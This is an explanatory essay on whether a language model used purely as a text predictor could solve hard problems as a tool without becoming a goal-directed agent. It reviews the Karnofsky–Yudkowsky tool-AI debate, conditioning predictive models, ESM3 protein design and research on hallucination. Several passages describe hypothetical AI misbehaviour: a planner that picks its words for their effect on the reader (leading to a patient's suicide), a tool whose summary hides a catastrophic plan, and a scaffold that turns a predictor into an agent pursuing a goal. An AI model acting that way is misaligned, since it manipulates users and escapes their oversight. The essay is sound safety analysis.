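# Could a general text predictor solve hard problems as a tool without becoming an agent?

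## What are a text predictor, a tool and an agent?

A language model is a text predictor, a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next piece. Developers make one by adjusting a large artificial neural network until its probabilities fit an enormous collection of human writing well. The model's task is narrow, but people write about nearly everything they do, so predicting their writing well requires reproducing a good deal of chess, contract law and chemistry.

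Some writers on AI safety see an opportunity in text predictors. Much of the worry about very capable AI concerns agents, which are systems that choose outputs whose effects would help achieve some goal. A capable agent with a bad goal would work against the people around it. A text predictor has no obvious goal of that kind. Someone could give it the opening of a valuable document, such as the plans for a machine nobody has built, read the continuation, and then decide what to do. The predictor would be a tool, meaning a system that returns an answer or a plan and leaves a person to decide whether to act on it.

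### Predicting the next piece of text

Engineers call the pieces of text tokens. A token is usually a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. During training, the network receives a passage up to some point and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. Over a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ the average is

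$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris". If the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.8, the loss on that token is $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$. If it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The training program then slightly adjusts each of the network's parameters, the numbers that training can change, in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats the process on more text.

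Log loss is lowest, on average, when the probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose that half of the passages with a certain opening continue one way and half continue another. A network that gives each continuation a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69, and one that gives 0.9 to either of them has an average loss of 1.20. So training pushes the network towards predicting what people would write next, and it favours true statements only to the extent that people write them. The passages are also fixed in advance, and nothing the network outputs during this training changes which one comes next, so no prediction can lower the loss through its consequences. People disagree about whether this is enough to prevent the network from having goals.

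A short loop of ordinary software generates text from a predictor. The loop draws one token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A few hundred rounds make a page. The text that starts the loop is called the prompt. Supplying a prompt is a form of conditioning, because the model predicts what would follow if someone had come across that text in the world.

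A text predictor's output depends heavily on the prompt. *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a set of short essays by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues from the summer of 2020, discussed the language model that OpenAI had announced that May. Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, described giving GPT-3 a prompt that opened with Sarah, a speaker who likes science. GPT-3 continued as Sarah and wrote favourably of science. When another prompt introduced Bob, who considers science nonsense, GPT-3 continued as Bob and wrote disparagingly of it. Askell's explanation was that many different people had written the training text, so the model had no single identity or set of beliefs that held from one prompt to the next.

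A model that has had only this training is a base model. It continues documents, so it might follow a question about tides with an answer, or with four more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers therefore add post-training. They train the model on example dialogues, and then usually on rewards. People or programs score whole answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to a commenter on *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023), a forum discussion, the base model provides the command of language, the example dialogues make it respond to instructions, and refusals of dangerous requests appear only after training on human feedback.

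Unlike training on prediction, training on rewards scores an answer by one of its effects, a judge's opinion of it. Nearly every commercial assistant has had this kind of post-training, so the good or bad behaviour of either a commercial assistant or a base model is weak evidence about the other.

### The argument over tools

The contrast between tools and agents took its usual form in a charity review. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded, did not recommend the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of his objections was that the institute simply assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, would be an agent. A reader soon reposted this objection separately as *Holden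 Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores each for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change some settings to get another. The software has no reason to trick the driver, because nothing in it is trying to get the driver to go anywhere. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are) to the behaviour of Google Maps, as to any behaviour, but no such function drives it.

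In Karnofsky's more exact version of the distinction, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely results of A and other actions that scored well. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, and Karnofsky thought they could do this for most or all modern software. It would then be a category error to say that such a program "wants" anything. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence inherently works by listing options and scoring them before acting on any.

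The idea came from an earlier correspondence between Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was sympathetic to the institute. Karnofsky described to him a two-line program that computes a prediction from the data and a hypothetical action, then prints the prediction. He argued that this would already be an AGI if the prediction function were good enough. Tallinn replied that the arrangement was unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the predictor for the action that best served some measurable goal, and then carried out that action. His example was a program that uses the predictor to find which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. When asked whether the conversion was that easy, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely". He had already called his own printing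 program enormously dangerous, since it would help its user get whatever the user wanted.

An older term, "oracle", overlaps with "tool". *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, Nick Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* allows that an oracle may be either a tool without goals or an agent confined to giving answers.

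Yudkowsky (2012) replied for the institute, which he co-founded, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He worked from a longer piece of pseudocode in the same correspondence, which loops over all possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and reports the action with the best score. He pointed out that no real planner can do this; even Google Maps does not check every route. A workable planner finds a good answer by some shortcut, so its answer depends on the shortcut as well as on the scoring rule. Hard problems require clever shortcuts. Computer scientists needed about thirty years, and purpose-built programs on a computer cluster, to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube position in at most twenty moves. To outdo humanity on such problems, a planner would have to do original research and write its own code. Yudkowsky concluded that a powerful tool would look much like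 a powerful agent on the inside, and that both would need the same specialists to make them safe.

His other main objection was that the final step, in which the tool reports to its user, is less harmless than it looks. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a search tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence that will make a cancer-curing protein, the user may be unable to check even that the protein folds as predicted. *Tools versus agents*, another response to Karnofsky's definition, noted that a catastrophic plan would appear on the tool's list as a series of dull instructions, such as to run an algorithm, fund a laboratory and write to a politician. The user would depend on the tool's own summary to see what the instructions would lead to.

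A program asked for understandable plans must score its explanations by their effect on the reader's mind. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how this goes wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner answers that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky wrote that "Just make suggestions" is "just more English", meaning that the phrase is reassuring but does not yet specify any program.

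The suicide example seriously weakens Karnofsky's definition. The imagined planner only displays text, so it counts as a tool, yet it chooses that text for its effect on the reader, as an agent would. *Superintelligence 15* separates two properties that the definition combines: oversight, the degree to which people keep a say in what the system does, and goal-directedness, the extent to which the system acts on preferences about outcomes. Google Maps has plenty of oversight and no goals, a confined agent has both, and the guide's imagined "autonomous tool", which reads scientific papers and produces popular science books all day, has neither. Showing that a system is safe in the way Karnofsky meant therefore requires showing both that it leaves decisions to people and that it is not goal-directed.

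Neither man was describing a text predictor, and their arguments apply to one only in part. The suicide example needs a program that ranks its outputs by what happens after someone reads them. Log loss doesn't rank them that way, which is a point in the predictor's favour. However, Karnofsky's reassurance relied on programmers being able to separate the calculation from its use because they had written both. Programmers write the loop that samples from a language model, but not the network's internal calculation, which has no labelled step where someone could confirm that nothing is weighing consequences. Karnofsky allowed that some routes to AGI might rule out a tool mode, and gave the example of a "black box" copy of a human mind. A network trained on human writing is also a black box, though it is far from a copied mind.

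### Why GPT-3 reopened the question

For most of the next decade, the argument applied to no existing system, because programs without goals were also narrow. GPT-3 was more general than most people had expected from prediction alone. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* lists tasks it could do from examples in the prompt, without training specific to any of them, including arithmetic, translation into English, unscrambling anagrams and the analogy questions from an American college entrance test. OpenAI had mainly enlarged an old design, to 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-3's predecessor had.

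The philosopher David Chalmers, another contributor to the collection by Zimmermann and colleagues, compared GPT-3 with Copycat, a program that his fellow student Melanie Mitchell had spent years writing to solve letter puzzles (if abc goes to abd, what does iijjkk go to?). When Mitchell tried the puzzles on GPT-3, it did reasonably well, though worse than Copycat. Askell noted in the same collection that GPT-3 was still below human level on most tasks. Chalmers was interested in the direction of this work, which he saw as a possible "mindless path" to general intelligence.

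David Chalmers did not think GPT-3 was much like an agent, since it seemed to him to have no goals or preferences beyond completing text. He called it "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents", or perhaps an engine that could drive many agents, and suggested that those agents might be what we should assess for agency. GPT-3 was a rough example of the general ability without a goal that Karnofsky had described. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a 2023 discussion of the dispute, one contributor credited Karnofsky with something like foresight about generative AI, but added that people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could because agents are worth more money.

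### Three places where agency could sit

Chalmers's remark contains a distinction that the rest of the argument depends on, between the trained network, the characters in its text, and the larger system that someone builds around it. Asking whether "the model" is an agent mixes up these three things.

If a prompt opens a novel about a general besieging a city, the model might continue it by having the general study the walls, reject one plan and choose another. The general is a simulated agent, which is a character or author with goals whose behaviour the model is predicting. The general pursues the goal with whatever skill the network can express in text. It is hard to say how much real planning is needed to predict a planner, but the text can at least contain good plans that serve the general's goals and that a reader could follow.

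A good predictor does not favour the ends of the characters it writes. If the story is heading towards the general's defeat, it gives high probability to the sentences in which he loses. A network that was an agent would tilt its predictions towards text that brought about some result, in the story or outside it, even though this made them less accurate. It might do so only on rare prompts. Askell's Sarah and Bob are evidence that GPT-3 had no opinion about science to promote, but they are poor evidence about a larger network or one that has been through reward training.

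Now suppose that a programmer connects the novel to a war game. Software puts the state of the game into the prompt, extracts the general's next order, carries it out and repeats. This software is a scaffold, and Tallinn's master program was an early description of one. The combined system tries to win the game, even though the network's parameters have not changed. A person can also do the scaffold's job. An officer who copies out the general's orders and follows them without judging them completes the same loop and contributes very little to the decisions.

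Any of these three can be present without the others, and each needs different evidence. A reader can spot a simulated agent in the output, at least when it is not hiding. Finding agency in the network requires studying what training produces and what the network calculates. Finding it in the scaffold, or in the habits of the people who use the output, requires looking at how an organisation uses the system.

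Some problems are hard because they are long, such as summarising ten thousand court judgments, and a predictor of human text faces no special obstacle there. The proposal matters most for problems that no person has yet solved, so the training text contains no example of the answer. Examples include proving an open theorem, finding a drug for an untreatable disease and making more powerful AI safe. The predictor needs to be more reliable when its completions are harder for a checker, meaning a person, test or program, to accept or reject correctly. One correct proof in a thousand attempts is a fine result if a program can verify proofs, but one sound plan for governing a new technology in a thousand is close to useless if nobody can tell which one it is.

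The question is therefore whether a model trained only to predict text can produce correct answers to problems that people have not solved, often enough for a checker to find them. Three conditions must also hold: the network chooses nothing for its effects, any agent it simulates does no harm through the text, and a person who understands the answer still decides what to do with it.

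## How would one prompt a predictor for a design that nobody has made?

The obvious prompt is a plain request for the design. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth imagines asking GPT-N, a hypothetical later version of GPT-3, for a fusion generator cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and nobody has yet built a power station that runs on it. GPT-N returns a design, and Wentworth builds it, finds that it powers his house, and puts the plans online. But the design can also be easily converted into a thermonuclear bomb. He could have learned this by asking GPT-N, but he didn't think to ask, and someone who has downloaded the plans eventually works it out.

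In this story, GPT-N has no goal and answers correctly, and a person makes every decision. Wentworth concludes that a tool AI, like a table saw, is safe only if its operator uses it safely. That is usually good enough for a saw, because anyone can see what the blade would do to a hand. But people want very capable AI for problems that are too complicated for them, where they are least likely to see the hazards or know what to ask. He compared the user to a two-year-old playing on top of the saw. The mistake is also permanent, because nobody can take back plans that have spread.

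One commenter objected that this was too obvious to be worth saying, since nothing is inherently safe. The usual case for tool AI is only that a tool would not work against its users, because it would not optimise for anything, which would remove one class of risks. Wentworth replied with a story about a bomber, possibly the B-52, that had identical levers for the flaps and landing gear side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting their wheels until someone put a little rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. Wentworth blamed the cockpit more than the pilots. He argued that a designer who deals with a hazard has one chance to get it wrong, whereas leaving it to users risks a mistake at every use, and users will sometimes make one. So a system that is useful on problems beyond human understanding has to do some of the safety work itself.

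The commenter saw the appeal of this but thought it too strong. Accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learned how accidents happen, and AI users could keep learning the same way. This is a fair answer for accidents that leave people around to learn from them, but a weaker one for garage bombs, where the first mistake might leave nobody to learn from it.

The narrower claim still holds after the exchange, because the scenario gives no reason to expect GPT-N to work against anyone. The problem arises because the person making the decisions did not understand the design, and the same thing would happen if a human engineer had drawn up the plans.

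### What usually follows the words "fusion generator"

Wentworth assumed that the request would work, but another commenter on *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* doubted it. Most text about fusion reactors says that nobody has a working one, and the exceptions are fiction and the writings of cranks. A model could hardly learn enough physics from its training text to design a reactor without also learning this. If a prompt then begins a document containing plans for a garage fusion generator, the accurate continuation is a short story or a crank's pamphlet. Making the model a better predictor does not help by itself, since it would also get better at recognising what kind of document this is.

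Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give a small demonstration in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a study of how to get useful work safely out of a predictor. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", alignment being the task of making AI systems do what people intend. The model wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution, then described in general terms what one would involve, which is a reasonable guess at what such an article would contain. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, after a research group that works on alignment, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution.

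The second result is less of an improvement than it looks. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the model had predicted an article presented as a solution to the problem, and that they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt at solving it. They tried each prompt once, on a model that had already been post-trained, so the two texts illustrate the difficulty but don't measure it.

### A prompt as evidence

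Hubinger and colleagues explain this behaviour by treating the prompt as evidence about the world. They start with an example of a physical camera from an earlier report by Paul Christiano and colleagues. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a model trained to predict what a camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. A thief might take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera so that the picture does not change. A perfect predictor of the picture would give the same output whether or not the diamond was there.

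In their analogy, a language model also has a "camera", which is the whole process that turns events into training text. Someone writes something, the writing gets onto the internet, and the developer's software collects it, filters it and cuts it into tokens. Predicting the output of this process well requires some model of the world in front of the camera, including parts that the camera never records directly, which Hubinger and colleagues call hidden states. For a document about a reactor, the hidden states would include the author's training, the year of writing, and whether the reactor runs.

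Conditioning then has two steps. The model first infers which hidden states would be likely to produce the observed text, which Hubinger and colleagues call back inference. It then predicts what text those states would produce next. If $o$ is the observed text and $s$ is a possible state of the world, the two steps are

$$P(s \mid o) \propto P(o \mid s)\,P(s)$$

$$P(\text{continuation} \mid o) = \sum_s P(\text{continuation} \mid s, o)\,P(s \mid o)$$

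A real network doesn't have to do this calculation in any recognisable form. Hubinger and colleagues list several rival accounts of what a language model might be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb. Their argument is about models that fit the predictive account, and they think current models plausibly do.

The inference can run backwards in time. If somebody digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. The inference also depends on what the model has learned, which makes it hard to steer. In Hubinger's example, the prompt is a report that he has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might continue the report by writing that he went home to his family. If its training text showed that he grew up in the Bay Area, the model might write about an earthquake instead.

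A user can condition a predictor only on observations, not directly on facts about the world. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of condition an observation conditional. For example, a user can condition on a document that reports a working reactor, or on a newspaper article about the reactor, but not on the fact that the reactor works. To convey a fact, the user has to supply observations that would be unlikely if it were false. An article seen at the *New York Times* website is decent evidence of what the newspaper published, while the words "New York Times" at the top of a prompt are poor evidence, because anyone can type them. Likewise, the model reads "assume that the following design works" as another sentence in the document, so its predictions depend on who tends to write sentences like that, and it doesn't necessarily assume that the design works.

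This can select authors in ways the user did not intend. The commenter who raised the problem of cranks also supposed that every easy reactor design can be turned into a bomb, that 99% of the people who invent one notice this and keep quiet, and that the other 1% write it up. A prompt written as the start of such a write-up therefore selects an inventor who missed the danger, even though few inventors do. This makes Wentworth's scenario somewhat worse than he described, because a user who forgets to ask about bombs would be reading an author who had overlooked them too.

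### Labels for date and source

As a remedy, the same commenter proposed training a new model on documents that are all labelled with their year of publication and subject matter. A user would then open the prompt with a label such as "2040, peer-reviewed physics publication", which few novels or pamphlets would carry. According to a further comment, software can collect dates, authors and websites automatically for a huge collection of text, but people would have to make finer judgements about what a paper does.

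Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar scheme that labels documents with their date and web address. Their preferred version puts the labels at random points in the text, so that the model learns to predict the label from the text as well as the text from the label. Before trusting a continuation, the user could then have the model predict its label and check whether it assigns most of the probability to a physics journal or to a short-story website.

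An example with invented numbers shows how much a label can change a model's prediction. Suppose a prompt opens with plans for a garage fusion generator, and the model initially gives a 60% probability that the plans are fiction, 39.9% that a crank wrote them, and 0.1% that they are a real design. Real designs would carry the label "peer-reviewed, 2040" half the time, while fiction and cranks' plans would each carry it one time in a thousand. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the label, then dividing by the total, raises the probability of a real design from 0.1% to about 33%.

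| Kind of document | Before the label | Chance of carrying it | Product | After the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 60% | 0.001 | 0.000600 | 40.0% |
| Crank writing | 39.9% | 0.001 | 0.000399 | 26.6% |
| Real design | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.000500 | 33.4% |

The label makes a real design more than three hundred times as probable, but the continuation is still fiction or nonsense two times out of three. The probability of a real design depends mostly on how often false documents carry the label. It is under 5% if one in a hundred false documents carries it, and about 98% if one in a hundred thousand does. This is why Hubinger and colleagues want developers to keep every label in the training data as genuine as they can. They think users could still put false labels in their prompts, as anyone asking for a document from 2040 must, because the model would have learned what labels mean from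 the training data alone.

A user can also add more observations to the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues consider the prompt "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could open either a serious book or an April Fools' joke. They suggest adding that the book was online on several different days, that it did not first appear on April 1st, and that reliable sources have published detailed analyses of it. In the fusion example, a second clue as strong as the label would raise the probability of a real design from 33% to over 99% if the two clues were independent. Often they won't be, because a novelist who invents a physics journal can also invent favorable reviews of the design.

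The year 2040 causes a separate problem. No training document has a genuine 2040 label, so the figure of one half in the example does not correspond to anything the model has seen, and the model has to extrapolate. It might predict what physicists will publish in 2040. Or it might, in effect, predict as if no text were written after the developers finished collecting data, in which case a document dated 2040 must be a present-day document with a false date.

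Hubinger and colleagues guessed that the models of their time mostly did the second. When they asked one of OpenAI's models whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic, it often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But its judgments were inconsistent. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. They also found an example in which adding a future date seemed to improve an answer, but removed it from the paper after deciding that the effect was not clearly real. These were informal trials on models that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

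Training on documents in date order might help, since each new document would then come from the future relative to the earlier ones. But most of the gaps between documents would be short, and practice at predicting next week's articles may not carry over to predicting articles from many years ahead. Hubinger and colleagues still think it quite likely that developers could train a model to generalise to the future.

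If prompts can't get a model to predict text from the future, users can get from it only what somebody might plausibly write today. Filling the prompt with overwhelming evidence that a finished fusion design exists today does not necessarily help, because the most likely explanation for the design might be a strange one, such as that an AI wrote it.

### Knowing that a design follows does not produce the design

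Even if the labels work perfectly and the model gives a probability of nearly 100% to a real design, it still has to output one. The labels change the first factor, $P(s \mid o)$, by making it probable that the author had a working reactor, but they don't help the model with the second, $P(\text{continuation} \mid s, o)$, which requires predicting the dimensions of the magnets and the current in each coil.

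A purer case is a prompt that gives a six-hundred-digit number, states truthfully that it is the product of two large primes, and ends with "The two primes are". The model could be certain that the correct primes come next. But nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find them, so a model without a new method could only spread its probability over numbers that look about right, and the user would get two convincing wrong numbers. Anyone could find the error by multiplying them together, but checking a reactor design is much harder.

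A model's knowledge may also be thin where a new design needs it. Hubinger and colleagues expect a language model to represent the immediate surroundings of people who write text in more detail than the rest of the world, because additional detail improves its accuracy less and less. A model can usually predict what physicists write about a reactor without working out how the hot gas inside it would behave, and it never has to work this out for a reactor that nobody has thought of.

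How the prompt divides up the work also matters. Hubinger and colleagues describe conditioning a model on an observation of a researcher starting a project, then having it predict an observation of the outcome a year later. The model doesn't see the year in between, so it has to predict what happened in it. A network does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so if it has to give the finished answer straight away, it can do very little of that year's work first.

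It is therefore better to prompt for the inquiry than for the answer. For the generator, the prompt might be the start of a laboratory notebook in which a researcher lists the known ways to confine a hot gas and asks why each has fallen short. The model would then generate further questions, partial calculations and abandoned ideas, using each one to predict the next. A published paper, by contrast, gives its result in the first paragraph and the argument for it afterwards. If the model guesses a result that early, the most likely continuation is an argument for it, however bad the guess was. In a notebook, the answer can come last, and the early entries can be used to find a better question.

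Hubinger and colleagues agree that writing out intermediate steps should let a model solve problems that it could not solve in one step. They add that trusting the steps means trusting whoever the model is predicting. The work on labels and sources therefore remains necessary, since unreliable researchers also write out their steps. A fusion notebook would also soon reach an entry that reports a measurement. The model can supply a plausible number, but nobody has run the experiment.

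### A protein made to order

The clearest case of prompting a predictor for a new artefact, then making and testing the result, is a fluorescent protein that Hayes, Rao and colleagues designed with a model called ESM3 (*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, *Science*, 2025).

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. The model ESM3 has tokens for amino acids, as a language model has tokens for fragments of words. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* describes further tokens that encode the arrangement of atoms around each amino acid, and the model also represents the protein's function. The training program hides some tokens, and the model predicts them from the others. A prompt is therefore a partial description of a protein. The user specifies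 some of the chain, shape or function, and the model fills in the rest. Hayes and colleagues trained the model in three sizes, the largest with 98 billion parameters, and its predictions improved with more training computation.

Fluorescent proteins give jellyfish and corals their glow, and biologists use them to mark molecules inside living cells. They are hard to design. According to the 2024 preprint of the paper, the protein chain has to fold into a barrel of eleven strands with a helix through the middle, where it forms a light-emitting structure out of its own atoms. No other kind of protein does this spontaneously.

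The best design, esmGFP, glowed as brightly as a natural fluorescent protein from the training data, according to heise online's *AI: Language model enables protein evolution in fast-forward mode*. Its sequence is only 58% similar to that of the closest known fluorescent protein, according to the developers' account in Biohub's *ESM3*. Other laboratories can repeat the test, because a public repository lists esmGFP and a second design, B8, as rings of DNA that make the bacterium *E. coli* produce them. The "500 million years" in the title is an estimate of how long natural fluorescent proteins would take to diverge by that much. The model did not go through that evolution generation by generation.

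So a predictor can complete the description of an object that nobody has made, and the object can work. One success does not show how often completions work. A low success rate matters less for proteins than it would for fusion reactors, because a laboratory can make and test many proteins.

ESM3 also avoids most of the trouble with fiction and cranks. Natural proteins come from organisms that lived, and evolution tends to remove sequences that do not work. ESM3's camera, in the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, points at the artefacts themselves, while a language model's points at what people have written about artefacts. Its training text includes many people's descriptions of reactors that would never run. Even for proteins, the results did not depend on prompting alone. The preprint reports that further training made models of every size follow prompts better, and that the larger models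 gained more and became better at the hardest prompts.

The fluorescent protein was also distantly related to natural ones. ESM3's training data included natural fluorescent proteins, each a working solution to the same problem. A language model asked to design the first practical fusion generator has no working example to start from.

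## Why are plausible completions often wrong, and can they be checked?

A text predictor produces right and wrong answers by the same process, so they tend to look alike. A reactor design that would never work can have the same headings, units and confident tone as one that would. Errors occur because the model copies people's mistakes, guesses where its training text has no pattern, makes small slips that add up over a long answer, and sometimes writes a worse answer than it could. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing for another.

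### Copying people's mistakes

A perfect predictor of human writing would repeat human errors as often as people make them. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called such errors imitative falsehoods and wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to provoke them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model they tested answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

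The best model result came from the largest GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, against 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. Many people write that broken mirrors bring bad luck, so a better predictor may repeat that claim more often. But few people write that 1241 × 123 is 14812, as GPT-3 answered (the product is 152,643), so a better predictor should make that mistake less often.

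Some of the effect comes from how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They tried candidates on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which lowered that model's score. This process produced 437 of the final 817 questions. But the trend also appeared in model families they had not used for filtering. On ordinary trivia questions worded the same way, larger models did better, as usual.

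The same thing happens with computer code. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code. Codex wrote buggier code when the prompt contained examples with subtle bugs than when the examples were clean, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a later study of tasks on which larger models do worse, points out that after a buggy prompt, larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones, though they fell further below their own performance after a clean prompt. Conditioning would predict this, since a bug is evidence about the programmer, and a better predictor makes more use of that evidence.

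Both results are from 2021, and commercial assistants have changed since. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), post-training reduces how often models repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Rewarding code that passes tests should likewise make a model less likely to write buggy code when its prompt contains bugs. But conditioning usually uses a base model, which has had no such training. Post-training also relies on someone knowing that a belief is mistaken. If every physicist has the same wrong idea about how to confine a hot gas, nobody will mark it as an error.

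### Guessing where there is no pattern

Even error-free training text would not prevent all errors. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked a version of DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Nobody can work out a birthday from other facts, so a model that did not learn the date from its training text can only guess or decline to answer.

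Their argument compares writing a statement with the easier-looking task of judging one. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. To turn a language model into a judge, call an item valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the fraction of items that this judge gets wrong (the subscript stands for "is it valid") and $\mathrm{err}$ is the fraction of the model's own output that is wrong, then

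$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements, which is usually much smaller than the number of plausible errors, and $\delta$ measures how miscalibrated the model is at the threshold. If a model is calibrated, then, for example, the statements it gives a 70% probability are true 70% of the time.

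The proof covers the two kinds of mistake the judge can make. If it accepts an error, the model must have assigned that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the accepted errors make up at least a proportional share of the model's output. If it rejects a valid statement, the model assigned that statement too little probability to pass the threshold. In a calibrated model, the missing probability has to go to other items below the threshold, and nearly all of those are errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of item makes up half of the test. So if a calibrated model misjudges 10% of the items, at least about 20% of what it writes will be wrong.

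The result depends on $\delta$ being small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that training on log loss makes it small. If a model gave too much probability to everything above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would lower its loss, and training should make such a simple change. They reprint OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the base model was well calibrated and the version after reward training was less so. This is reasonable evidence for their argument, though it covers one old model and questions with four possible answers.

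The bound is simpler for facts with no pattern behind them. Alan Turing found that the fraction of a sample made up of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem subtracts correction terms from this bound, but they come to only about one percentage point for a calibrated model with a billion training examples and 364 possible wrong dates.

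The rule about facts seen once applies to birthdays but not to reactor designs, which someone who understood the physics well enough could work out. The general bound is still relevant. A calibrated model that is poor at telling working designs from broken ones will write many broken ones unless it declines to answer.

A pure predictor is at a disadvantage when it should decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues reject the popular claim that all language models must hallucinate, or produce confident, plausible falsehoods. A program that answered from a small database and a calculator, and otherwise output "I don't know", would never hallucinate, but it would be a terrible predictor of text. Published reactor plans give a figure for the coil current, so a model that predicts published plans will give one too, even if nothing in its training supports the figure.

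*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier form of this theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines a fact as something the document distribution contains. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if it's true, so the first correct design for a garage fusion generator would count as a hallucination. The 2025 version avoids this by letting the theorist choose which statements count as errors. But the model has no list of these errors, and it can't learn from its training text which new statements are true.

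Post-training could teach a model to admit uncertainty, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, more than admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a 90% target, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the same guess loses six points on average.

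Some evidence suggests that calibration is a separate skill from accuracy and that developers can train it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the more accurate of several leading models were not reliably better calibrated or less prone to hallucinate, and that a model with four billion parameters could match leading models on calibration.

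Progress on invented facts has been uneven. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist, using almost 40,000 answers from each of five models. The invented share of package mentions ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. An earlier study found 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024 on this measure. Two years of general improvement therefore did not remove the problem for models that people commonly use. Most of the five were smaller or older than the leading models of 2026, so the result does not show whether the leaders improved.

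### Small mistakes in a long answer

Suppose that an answer takes 200 steps, each step has a 99% chance of being right, and one wrong step ruins the result. The chance that all of them succeed is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

If a text predictor gets each step right 99.9% of the time, its chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake is about 82%. People often use this calculation to argue that text predictors can't do long pieces of work. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that every mistake ruins the result and that none is repaired.

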